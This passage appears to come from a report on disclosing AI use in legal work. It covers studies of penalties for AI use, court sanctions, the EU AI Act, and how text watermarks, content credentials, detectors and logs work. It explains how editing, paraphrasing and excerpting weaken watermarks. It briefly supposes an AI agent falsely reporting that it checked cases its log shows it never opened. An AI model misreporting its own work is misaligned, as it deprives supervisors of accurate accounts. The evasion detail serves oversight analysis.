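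Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had people count emojis in grids for a bonus of up to £1, with or without an AI system's answers. A second group of 491 people could then spend some of their own money, for no gain, to destroy the counters' bonuses. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who had used AI for every grid. They also punished people who reported no AI use more harshly than people whom the software had recorded as not using it. Success at counting emojis depends almost entirely on effort, so the penalties for using AI on a legal memo would probably be smaller. The distrust of people who reported no AI use is more relevant to a partner who asks every student about AI, because students who truthfully say they didn't use it may not be believed.

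The best evidence that the penalty can disappear comes from software companies, where engineers review each other's code before using it. In 2025 Gai and colleagues had 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company rate the same piece of code (*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*). Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author 9% less competent, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Overall, the penalty was 0.31 standard deviations, but it was 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had.

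Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a similar test with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 98% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, each with a note stating whether the author had used AI and a label giving the author's rank. Rated competence differed by 0.07 standard deviations between the code labeled as AI-assisted and the rest, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one in China. Some reviewers may not have noticed the note, which would hide any effect. Reviewers mentioned AI in 12% of their feedback on the code labeled as AI-assisted and in 3% of their feedback on the rest.

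The rank label did affect reviewers, who thought the same code was worse and its author less competent when the label gave a junior title. A summer student who discloses AI use may therefore face doubts that a partner would not, whatever colleagues think about AI.

The penalty for using AI hasn't faded everywhere, as Atlassian found in 2026. In its experiment with 961 US knowledge workers, participants read the same email summarizing a business proposal. Those who learned that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. The penalty for seeming lazy almost vanished among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use. Atlassian concludes that the real fix is to change the culture, but it didn't assign people to teams at random, so teams that celebrate AI may attract people who already like it.

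None of these experiments involved a partner reading an associate's brief. They measured opinions of the drafter, and a supervisor who trusts a draft less may have good reason to. But the drafter loses trust whether or not that distrust is justified. Schilke and Reimann write in their article for the University of Arizona that people lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it. If they lose twice as much, keeping quiet still loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Lawyers rarely trace a correct citation back to a chatbot, so a drafter who expects the output to be right will usually expect to go undetected.

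### Threats of dismissal

A threat to dismiss anyone who uses AI, like the one in *Lifetime Well*, may deter some people from using it, but it probably makes those who still use it less candid. Under such a threat, a drafter who admits using AI is certain to lose the job, while one who says nothing loses it only if somebody finds out.

The effect of dismissal threats on candor about AI use is inferred from incentives, since no study seems to have compared firms that make such threats with firms that don't. The experiments show that people expect a penalty and change their behavior when others can see their AI use, but the penalties were low ratings or small sums of money. The risk of losing a job would probably have a stronger effect.

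*Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a federal case in Mississippi that the NYSBA article describes, shows that a restriction on AI use can fail. A junior lawyer drafted a memorandum with false citations in an age discrimination case, and her firm responded by limiting AI use to one case management program. She broke the new policy, and the court learned that at least ten of her filings contained AI fabrications. She admitted using Grok, a general chatbot, for research and drafting, and told the court, "I made a big mistake. I was lazy." She and her two supervisors had taken a course on the ethics of AI. The case does not show whether the restriction made her more secretive or whether she would have behaved the same way under any policy.

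A firm could instead dismiss people for citing cases they haven't read, or for lying about AI. Under either rule, an honest drafter would have no reason to hide using a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a federal judge who has a similar rule for law clerks. They may use AI to find a starting point for research but must verify everything, and the judge calls citing invented cases "a terminable offense." A clerk who has already filed a false citation would still be tempted to conceal it, but a clerk about to hand over a draft would not.

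### Judges' chambers

A judge's chambers are a short delegation chain. Law clerks and interns research and draft rulings, and the judge signs them. These rulings bind people, and no opponent sees a draft before the court issues the ruling.

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors, which the judges later traced to their staff's use of AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in an opinion that misquoted real cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in schools, in an order that named people who were not parties to the case. Both judges explained the cause in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, which he published in October.

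Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already prohibited this, but he had told staff the rule only verbally and has since put it in writing. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. In both chambers, the draft reached the public docket before the usual review. A warning from the intern or the clerk might have led someone to stop the draft, but the usual review might have caught the errors without one.

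Judge Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The court's order in *Lifetime Well* gives local counsel much the same protection. A judge who receives the cases with the draft doesn't need to know whether Perplexity helped write it.

Jaitley and colleagues provide the best figures on how other chambers handle AI. They surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of the 108 who answered a question about policy for their staff, 33% permitted or encouraged AI use, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. The rest had no staff.

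The categories of "prohibited" and "permitted" are imprecise. One judge who formally prohibited AI let clerks use it for legal research on Westlaw, and another who permitted it did not let AI "reason or write for us". A clerk in the first judge's chambers could use Westlaw's AI tool and still sincerely answer "no" to a question about AI. Several comments from judges who permit AI mention independent verification, but only one mentions disclosure ("permitted with disclosure and permission").

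About 45% of the judges said their staff did not use AI in their work, but others said they didn't know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underreport their staff's use than to overreport it. They are surely right, since a judge in Neals's position would have reported that nobody in chambers used AI for research.

One judge without an official policy lets clerks and lawyers use AI, search Google or call a cousin, as long as the arguments have merit and the cases are real. "I really don't care about the source," the judge wrote. That position is coherent for a judge who checks the cases, but it would not have helped Neals or Wingate, whose drafts went out before anyone had checked the cases in them.

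### Clients

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 does not require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI. They must tell a client who asks, and a client whose contract or written guidelines for outside lawyers require it. They must also raise the subject themselves in several situations, including when the use of AI affects the fee and when its output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle based on a predicted outcome. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that may learn from it and reveal it to others, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough to obtain that consent.

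A lawyer's duty to answer the client implies a duty to ask colleagues. Suppose the packaging company's general counsel asks the Chicago partner whether anyone used AI on the brief. The partner believes nobody did, but would have to ask the associate, the student and the second firm before giving an honest answer. The partner might also learn that the student had typed the company's confidential information into a chatbot, when the company had a right to decide beforehand whether to allow that.

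Some companies forbid outside lawyers from using generative AI without written consent, while others want their lawyers to use it and charge less. These terms bind the firm that agrees to them, so if the Chicago firm promises not to use AI without consent and the second firm hasn't, the Chicago firm has to pass the condition on. Otherwise it may break its promise by filing the second firm's section.

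Clients may react to disclosure as colleagues do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The comparison may overstate the penalty for mentioning AI, because "never" is itself a selling point. Patients choosing a doctor from an advertisement also know much less about the doctor than a general counsel knows about a firm after working with it for years.

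Consulting has a well-known example of late disclosure. Deloitte Australia had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review a computer system that the government uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The employment department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to one of his colleagues. He also found other invented references and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

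A corrected version appeared in October. In the description of its methods, Deloitte now said it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it had not mentioned in the first version. The department itself had licensed and hosted the tool. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

If Deloitte had disclosed its use of GPT-4o in the July version, readers would have had a warning but would not have known which references were false. Rudge did not need this warning because he knew his colleague's work. He also noticed that in the corrected report Deloitte had sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular source. The October disclosure did not settle that doubt. To settle it, Deloitte would have had to show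 what evidence its staff had when they wrote each claim.

### What firms require at hand-off

Most of the firm policies revealed in sanctions cases regulate whether lawyers may use AI and whether they must check its output. The court decisions in *Lexos*, *Billups* and the Pinsent Masons matter don't mention any firm requirement that a drafter tell the next person in the chain that AI was used.

Butler Snow's rule on written permission came closest to requiring this disclosure. If the partner in *Johnson* had followed it, the practice group leader would have known about the use of ChatGPT. The lawyer who signed and filed the motions might still not have known, because the request would have gone to the practice group leader and not been attached to the draft.

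Software teams sometimes disclose AI use in the commit message, a short note that an engineer attaches to each code change. The Microsoft experiment used this kind of note. A commit message stays with the change when another engineer takes over the work, whereas the student's email to the associate would never have reached local counsel in Kansas, even if it had mentioned the chatbot.

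## Watermarks, content credentials and AI-text detectors

Technology companies have tried to attach information about AI use to the text itself, so that it reaches later readers even if nobody mentions it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can recognize with the right key. Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file. A detector estimates from the wording, without any such mark, whether AI wrote a text.

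Watermarks, content credentials and AI-text detectors all work best on text that nobody has changed since the AI produced it, but the people in a delegation chain spend most of their time changing text. If any of these tools worked perfectly, local counsel could check the noon PDF for AI use without calling anyone in Chicago.

### How a watermark gets into the text

A watermark changes how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known early method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Treating each token as a word for simplicity, it works like this:

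1. The software combines the previous word with a secret key, a long number that the provider keeps to itself.
2. The result sets a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into favored words and the rest. The same key and the same previous word always give the same split.
3. The software slightly raises the model's scores for the favored words, then picks a word in the usual way.
4. It does the same for the next word, with a new split.

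The words "contract" and "agreement" might be about equally likely after "the supplier breached the", so a small boost to one can determine which appears. But a small boost won't displace "Procedure" after "Federal Rules of Civil". The text reads as ordinary prose in both cases. Famous citations and exact quotations are also highly predictable, so they carry little of the watermark, although a supervisor has more reason to check them than the prose around them.

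Anyone with the key can test a text later without access to the model. The testing software works out the favored list at each position and counts how many of the words were on their lists. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up paper, gives the formula for comparing that count with chance. If half of the vocabulary is favored at each step, the formula becomes:

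z = (s − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of words in the text, and s is the number of favored words among them. The numerator is the surplus of favored words over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose the chatbot's reply to the student has 200 words, of which 130 are favored. About 100 would be favored by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is the excess of 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.24. Text without a watermark would score that high less than once in 50,000 times.

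### What editing and excerpting do to the signal

If the supervising partner rewrites half of the reply, the 100 surviving words still include about 65 favored ones, and the partner's 100 new words include about 50 by chance. With 115 favored words in total, z falls to 2.12, a score that about 2% of unwatermarked texts would reach. If a colleague instead copies a 40-word excerpt containing 26 favored words, the proportion is still 65%, but z is only 1.90 because the excerpt is so short.

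| Text tested | Words | Favored words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.24 |
| The reply after a supervisor rewrites half | 200 | About 115 | 100 | 2.12 |
| Excerpt from the reply | 40 | 26 | 20 | 1.90 |
| Twelve-page brief that keeps 100 words of the reply | 3,600 | About 1,815 | 1,800 | 0.50 |

The twelve-page brief is closest to the packaging case, where the associate expands a short outline into a long argument. The chatbot's words are still there, but 3,500 human words mask their signal. Software can get around this by scoring each passage separately, but each score then rests on less text, and the more passages it tests, the more will score high by chance.

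A watermark is much easier to detect in a long document that AI wrote throughout. If the chatbot had written all 3,600 words at the same rate of favored words, z would be 18, and it would still be 9 after the partner rewrote half of them. A detector can therefore find the watermark in a heavily edited AI-written brief, yet miss a small AI contribution to a brief that people wrote. That contribution may be the part that matters, as in *Lexos*, where ChatGPT had supplied nearly all of the citations.

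These calculations assume that the partner rewrites whole paragraphs. Changes scattered through the text weaken the watermark more, because the list of favored words at each position depends on the words before it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that changing one word makes the words just after it score as if there were no watermark. The effect is smaller if the list depends on fewer preceding words.

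In the 2023 follow-up paper, researchers needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly two pages, to detect the watermark in text that people had paraphrased, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Xia Han and colleagues found in 2025 that paraphrasing and translation could also greatly weaken Google's newer watermark. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that watermarks may be less reliable in ordinary text than in very long text. It exempts text under 200 tokens, which could easily be a paragraph of a brief, because even the best methods often can't mark it with basic reliability.

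### SynthID-Text

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, is the best-documented one in everyday use. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced it in May 2024, and Google made the tool open source that October, when Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described it in the journal *Nature*. As Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains, it also influences the choice among words that are about equally likely. But it uses a knockout tournament instead of a list of favored words:

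1. The software draws a set of candidate words according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times.
2. The key and the preceding words give each different word a random score of 0 or 1 for every round.
3. The software pairs off the candidates. In each pair the word with the higher score goes through, and a tie is settled at random.
4. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores, until one word is left. That word goes into the text.

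With eight entrants, there are three rounds. After "the supplier breached the", the eight might be "contract" five times, "agreement" twice and "warranty" once. "Contract" is still the most likely winner, but "agreement" can win if it scores well. If all eight entrants are "Procedure", the tournament doesn't affect which word is chosen.

Winning words tend to have more 1s than expected by chance. The testing software therefore recalculates the scores for every word in a text and averages them. The average should be near one half without a watermark and higher with one. Editing weakens this signal because new words have average scores and changing a word can also change the scores of its neighbors.

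SynthID-Text has two modes, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. One reduces quality slightly to strengthen the watermark, and the other preserves quality. Averaged over all possible keys, the second mode gives each word the same chance of appearing as it had without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues tested this mode on about 20 million replies in live Gemini chats and found no loss of quality. The watermark required negligible extra computation, and in tests on several publicly available models it was easier to detect than watermarks from existing methods.

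The live test is good evidence that a provider can watermark text for a huge number of users without annoying them. It measured the quality of the replies when users received them, so it can't show how many still had a detectable watermark after a student pasted them into an outline and an associate rewrote the outline.

### Which providers watermark text, and who can check

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. For most other major providers, the public evidence in late 2026 consists of promises to watermark text. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the part of the code on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Amazon or DeepSeek. The signatories have committed to watermarking longer passages of text, but a signature doesn't show that a particular product already does so.

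A partnership with Google is also weak evidence that a company watermarks its text. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency. SynthID also marks images, audio and video, so a partner may use it without watermarking any text.

Local counsel would also need access to the testing software. Under the code, providers must normally offer it free of charge, but they may restrict the test for watermarks in ordinary text to verified experts, because its results can mislead people. Bontcheva and colleagues list examples such as regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Law firms are not among the examples, so a partner might have to persuade each provider that checking an associate's draft is a legitimate need.

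Each provider has its own key, so a test for Gemini's watermark finds nothing in text from ChatGPT. A supervisor who doesn't know which chatbot the student used would have to run every provider's test. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for example with a shared testing service or a public signal in the text showing which test to run. A lawyer may also hesitate to upload an unfiled brief to another company's server. The code requires providers to keep such uploads confidential and delete them right after the test, but the client may still be entitled to refuse the upload.

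A negative result would be only weak evidence that the text wasn't AI-drafted. The text could still come from a provider that doesn't watermark, from a model running on someone's own computer, or from a chatbot that does watermark but whose wording the associate has since replaced.

### Content credentials

Content credentials record in a file how it was made, much as a photo file can record the camera and the date. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard. Its *Content Credentials* describes a way to store information about a file so that readers can verify it cryptographically and detect tampering.

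A program that supports the standard writes statements about the file, such as which AI system produced it and when. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the content changes. Then it signs the statements and the hash with a private cryptographic key. The recipient's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the recipient knows who signed the statements and that nobody has altered the content since.

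A content credential is a much clearer signal than a watermark's z-score, and it can carry more information. The code encourages providers to include the time and the names of the AI system and the company. For the packaging brief, a credential might show that a named chatbot produced the outline on a Tuesday afternoon. The signature guarantees only that the signer made these statements, not that they are true, so the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

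Content credentials have a weakness in delegated work because they are attached to a file, while people in the chain often pass on only text. When the student copies the chatbot's reply from a browser into Word, any credentials in the original page or file are left behind, and the new document's metadata may show only the student's name. Printing and scanning a document also discards its metadata, and many law firms strip metadata from documents before sending them out to protect confidential client information.

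C2PA has tried to make credentials survive copying. Its current standard has three ways of attaching them to text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library that implements them. A web page can carry them in its code, and structured text can hold them in a comment or header block. For plain text, the software converts the credential into invisible characters called variation selectors and places them among the visible ones. Variation selectors normally adjust how the preceding character looks. Unicode, the standard character set for computers, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte.

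Constable and Hadley (2026) point out in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that this use of the characters violates Unicode's rules for them. They wrote the paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, which had recently agreed that information about AI use belongs in a document's formatting, not in its characters. They reported that Microsoft would argue for leaving plain text out of the EU's marking rules. The final code still requires a watermark in plain text, but not metadata, on the ground that such text "cannot transport metadata".

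Even if every invisible character reaches the Word file, the credential covers only the exact text the chatbot produced. Once the associate changes a sentence, the hash no longer matches. The software can then detect that the text has changed, but not what changed or whether the change improved it. Copying only part of the reply may omit the credential altogether.

C2PA also allows credentials to be stored in a separate repository, and suggests this for file formats that cannot hold them. A firm could store the credentials for its drafts this way, and newer versions could refer back to older ones. But co-counsel would need compatible software and access to the repository. In a chain of five people at three firms, the record breaks if any one of them pastes the text into a new document.

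### Marking and labeling under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems professionally. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. Deployers must disclose the use of AI only for certain kinds of content, including some published text.

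These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gave providers of systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Most of the popular chatbots were on the market before August, so the marking duty has applied to them for only a few days. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

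The code of practice, which the EU published in June 2026, sets out how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by some other means. The code divides AI-generated text into two groups:

- Text in a container, such as a PDF, a Word document or a web page, needs both signed metadata and a watermark.
- Free-form text, such as a reply in a chat window, needs only a watermark, and none at all if it is shorter than 200 tokens.

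A student who asks a chatbot to export a Word file may therefore get a document with both marks, while one who copies the same text from the chat window gets only the watermark. The packaging case involves copying from the chat window.

Providers do not have to mark output when the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input. This exemption has the same weakness as Miami-Dade's exemption for edits to grammar and clarity. The provider also has to decide in advance which features count as standard editing.

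The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their output. It probably would not require a mark on a brief that a student in Chicago drafts for a court in Kansas. Providers may find it simplest to watermark all their output everywhere, but a Kansas lawyer cannot assume that they do.

### Signed documents and the exception for human review

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered a text only if the text is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This requirement covers almost none of the text that professionals hand to one another. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude professional correspondence, documents on a company's internal network and a consultant's advice to a client on complying with the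 law. The associate could therefore email the outline to co-counsel without a label.

Court briefs are harder to classify. Anyone can read them once they are on a public docket, and the Commission counts the administration of justice as a matter of public interest. But lawyers write them to persuade a judge, not to inform the public, so the duty probably doesn't cover them.

Reports that companies and governments publish are more clearly covered, but the deployer need not disclose AI use if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A signed professional document seems a likely candidate for this exception.

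The signature helps with only one of the conditions, because it identifies someone who accepts responsibility but does not show that anyone reviewed the text. Signatures like those of the two lawyers in *Lexos* who had read neither brief would not bring a published report within the exception.

The Commission requires the review to be done by people with relevant knowledge, who must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval is not enough. By that standard, neither the partner at Pinsent Masons who approved the letter without opening the rule nor the practice group leader in *Johnson* who scanned a motion would have reviewed the text. The exception also stops applying if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review. A drafter who checks every source and then asks a chatbot to improve the prose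 has to check again or add a label. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If Deloitte had published its Australian welfare report in Europe under these rules, it would have struggled to rely on the exception. The report concerned a government service, and a reviewer who checked the facts would probably have found that some of the references didn't exist. The duty would fall on whichever organization had authority over the use of AI. That could be disputed when a consultancy writes a report with a tool its client hosts. Within an organization, the Commission treats the employer, not the individual employee, as the deployer. The same applies when the organization brings in freelancers and keeps the work under its control.

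The exception has a reasonable purpose. If publishers had to label every text that AI had helped to draft, labels would soon appear on a large share of official reports, and readers would learn little from them. Exempting reviewed text also rewards organizations for reviewing it. Similarly, some judges care whether a lawyer checked the citations rather than where they came from.

A reader cannot tell whether the review took place. Under the code by Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories without established editorial procedures must have a policy on human review and identify who is responsible, but they do not have to document the review of each text. An unlabeled report may have been written by people, written by AI and carefully reviewed, or written by AI and approved by a manager without real review. The exception would be much more useful to a supervisor later in the delegation chain if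 it required a verification record that the organization could hand over with the report.

### Detectors and their error rates

A detector can analyze any text, including text from providers that don't watermark. Most detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI tends to choose predictable words.

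Legal writing is difficult for the second method because lawyers repeat statutory language, legal tests and stock phrases. In 2023 some detectors rated the US Constitution as AI-written. Its text appears so often in training data that language models can predict nearly every word.

Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI's own, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it six months later. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported the same year that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. A law firm that used such detectors to check its lawyers' drafts would have wrongly accused non-native English speakers far more often than their colleagues.

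The better commercial detectors have since improved a great deal. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several on almost 2,000 passages by people and on AI-written counterparts. The best one, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. The passages included news articles, reviews and resumes, but no court briefs or audit reports. Each passage was also either human or AI text, whereas a brief that has passed through an associate, a chatbot and two firms is a mixture.

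Bontcheva and colleagues were less confident in June 2026, writing that methods for recognizing unmarked AI text were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements. The code therefore makes these methods optional and lets providers restrict the results to experts. Both assessments could be right, because a detector can do very well on clean passages and still be too unreliable to meet a legal duty that covers every kind of text, in every language, after any amount of editing.

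A detector's low error rate can mislead a supervisor who ignores how common AI drafts are. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 drafts through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written drafts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 20% of the drafts are AI-written, it flags 180 of those 200 and 8 of the 800 human ones, so 96% of the flagged drafts are AI-written. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 18 of those 20 and about 10 of the 980 human ones, so only 65% of the flagged drafts are AI-written and the writers of the rest are wrongly accused.

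Drafts by summer associates in 2026 are more likely to have the opposite problem. If 90% of 1,000 drafts are AI-written, nearly every draft the detector flags is AI-written. But the detector also passes 90 AI drafts along with 99 human ones, so almost half of the drafts it clears are AI-written. A partner at such a firm would learn little from a flag, since most drafts are AI-written anyway, and would be wrong to assume that an unflagged draft was written by a person.

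Detectors may also make errors about the same people repeatedly. If a detector flags an associate's memo because the associate writes formally and predictably, it will probably flag the next one too. The second flag may repeat the first error, even though it looks like confirmation. Two detectors can also make the same mistakes if they rely on similar features of the text. The firm in *Lifetime Well* ran at least two detectors on its clerk's explanations.

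### Why a mark or score cannot show that anyone checked

A valid credential is strong evidence that a particular system produced the file, and a high watermark score on a long text is strong evidence that a model using the tested key wrote much of it. An AI-text detector's score is weaker evidence because it depends on how closely the text resembles AI writing, though it may justify asking whether AI was used. If a clerk says that no AI was involved but the watermark test gives a z-score of 18, the supervisor has good reason to ask again.

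None of these results depends on whether the text is true. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the EU's labels are not meant to inform people about "the trustworthiness of the content", only about its artificial origin. The results also don't depend on whether anyone opened the sources, because reading a case leaves no trace in the words of the brief.

The chatbot's 200-word reply, with its 130 favored words, has a z-score of 4.24. If an associate reads all eight cases, finds that they exist and support the argument, and changes nothing, the score stays the same. If another associate opens none of the cases but rewrites half of the prose to suit the partner's taste, the score drops to 2.12. A partner who trusted the score would worry more about the first draft, even though it is the only one whose cases were checked.

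If the first associate had found a fake case and deleted the 25 words about it, the score would have fallen to about 4.0. Deleting a real case of the same length would have had the same effect.

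## Logs and working papers as records of how a draft was made

A log of the student's chat and the associate's edits would show which case the associate deleted and when, which a watermark score would not. Companies already keep many such records, usually for security, billing or legal reasons, and a supervisor could use them to trace where a passage came from.

### What AI tools and document systems record

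A full log of a chatbot's work would include the user, the time, the model and its version, the prompt, the output and any documents the chatbot retrieved. Products differ in how much of this they keep, and where. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log for Copilot, the AI assistant in Word and other Microsoft office programs, records the user, the time, the program and the files Copilot drew on, but not the wording of the prompt and reply. Microsoft stores the prompts and replies in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which an administrator with the right permissions can search. OpenAI lets companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise export their conversations, with the times and any uploaded files.

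An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, opening documents and editing a file. Its log can list every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can export a record of each prompt, each request to a model and each action, including whether the action succeeded. By default, the record includes each prompt's length but not its text. It also shows whether a person approved an action at the time or a setting had allowed it in advance, which helps readers judge how closely a person was watching.

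A supervisor can use these records to test an agent's account of its own work. If the agent reports that it checked eight cases but its log shows that it opened only five, the report is wrong. The Pinsent Masons chat logs similarly recorded that the program had tried to look up the insolvency rule and failed. But an agent may take hundreds of actions on one brief, and a partner with an evening to review it won't read them all.

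Other systems record what people do. A document management system keeps each version of a file and the name of whoever saved it. Westlaw keeps a history of a user's searches and the documents they opened. In *Cassata*, that history might have supported the associate's account of copying the other lawyer's brief by showing that she had opened it.

### An invented log entry

Suppose that the Chicago firm has its own AI research tool, connected to a case-law database, and the student uses it instead of a public chatbot. The log might contain this entry:

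| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Summer student, firm account |
| Time | 9 June 2026, 3.42 pm |
| Matter | Packaging company, opposition to dismissal |
| Model | Research model, version 4.1 |
| Prompt | Outline our argument against dismissal and list supporting cases |
| Output | Four headings and eight cases (full text saved) |
| Sources retrieved | Six court opinions |
| Later action | User copied the reply at 3.51 pm |

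The associate could learn from this which AI tool produced the outline and what the student had asked for. The most useful detail is that the tool listed eight cases but retrieved only six opinions. The associate could compare the two lists to find the cases that the model had supplied without a source, and look those up first.

The entry doesn't show whether those two cases exist, since a model can recall real cases from its training as well as invent them. It also doesn't show whether the six retrieved opinions support the argument, or whether the student read any of the cases. The student copied the reply after nine minutes, which is too short to read eight opinions, but could have read them that evening or on paper. Even a Westlaw history showing all eight opinions open for ten minutes each would be weak evidence of reading, because people leave documents open while they do something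 else.

The prompt also shows that the student asked only for supporting cases, so the tool may have left out decisions that went against the client. No citation check would find such an omission, but a partner who saw the prompt might ask for another search.

### Where the record breaks

In the original version of the packaging case, the student uses a personal account, so the firm's AI log is empty. The version history of the Word file might show that 400 words were added all at once at 3.51 pm. This would suggest that the student pasted them, but they could have come from a chatbot, an old brief or the student's own notes. Once the student goes back to law school in August, the firm would have to ask a former employee for the chat.

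The record also breaks when a draft moves between firms. Co-counsel's document system starts a new history when someone saves the Chicago firm's draft into it, and the Chicago firm's system does the same when the draft comes back with a section on damages. A history kept in signed file metadata would break at the same points. In *Lacey*, K&L Gates could have logged every keystroke by its own lawyers and still not have learned that Ellis George had used AI tools.

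An empty log therefore means either that nobody used AI or that somebody used it where the firm couldn't see. Strict rules about the firm's own tools may make the second more likely, because a student who wants a quick answer without the partner seeing the question can use a phone.

The firms could repair the record by sending each other the relevant log entries with the draft. None of the firms in the sanctions cases seems to have done so. Courts later reconstructed the drafting history from sworn statements, emails and, in the Pinsent Masons matter, chat logs.

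### Court orders to keep prompts

Judge Kang, who sanctioned the two lawyers in *Hill*, requires lawyers and parties who use AI tools to keep records "sufficient to establish and corroborate their compliance", in case the court asks for them. The rule is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023), which suggests "keeping records of all prompts or inquiries" sent to outside AI tools. The order first took effect in July 2023. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), Kang quoted the later version that applied to that case.

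The records a lawyer needs depend on which part of the order they have to prove they followed. One part requires lawyers who use AI to comply with protective orders, which limit who may see confidential evidence, and with their duties regarding privileged information. Saved prompts are very good evidence of whether a lawyer did so, because they show exactly what the lawyer typed. Another part requires lawyers to be trained in the tools and to understand their risks, and saved prompts are poor evidence of either.

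Judge Martínez-Olguín, of the same court, is stricter. Her order, quoted in *Oneto v. Watson* (2025), makes lawyers responsible for keeping all prompts to generative AI tools "in the event those records become relevant at any point". Unlike Kang's wording, hers doesn't allow for some other adequate record.

The record-keeping passages of both orders mention prompts but not replies. The student's prompt asked for cases without naming any, so the prompt alone would not show which of the eight cases came from AI. Running it again might produce a different list, because the software picks words partly at random and the provider may have replaced the model. Most chat products save prompts and replies together, so a lawyer can keep both by exporting whole conversations. A lawyer who copies only the prompts into a spreadsheet to comply with the order will not have the replies, which are more useful.

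### Whether an opponent can demand the logs

When a lawyer saves every prompt, the other side in a dispute may want to see the file. Two American doctrines may keep it private. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, and most strongly protects a lawyer's opinions and strategy.

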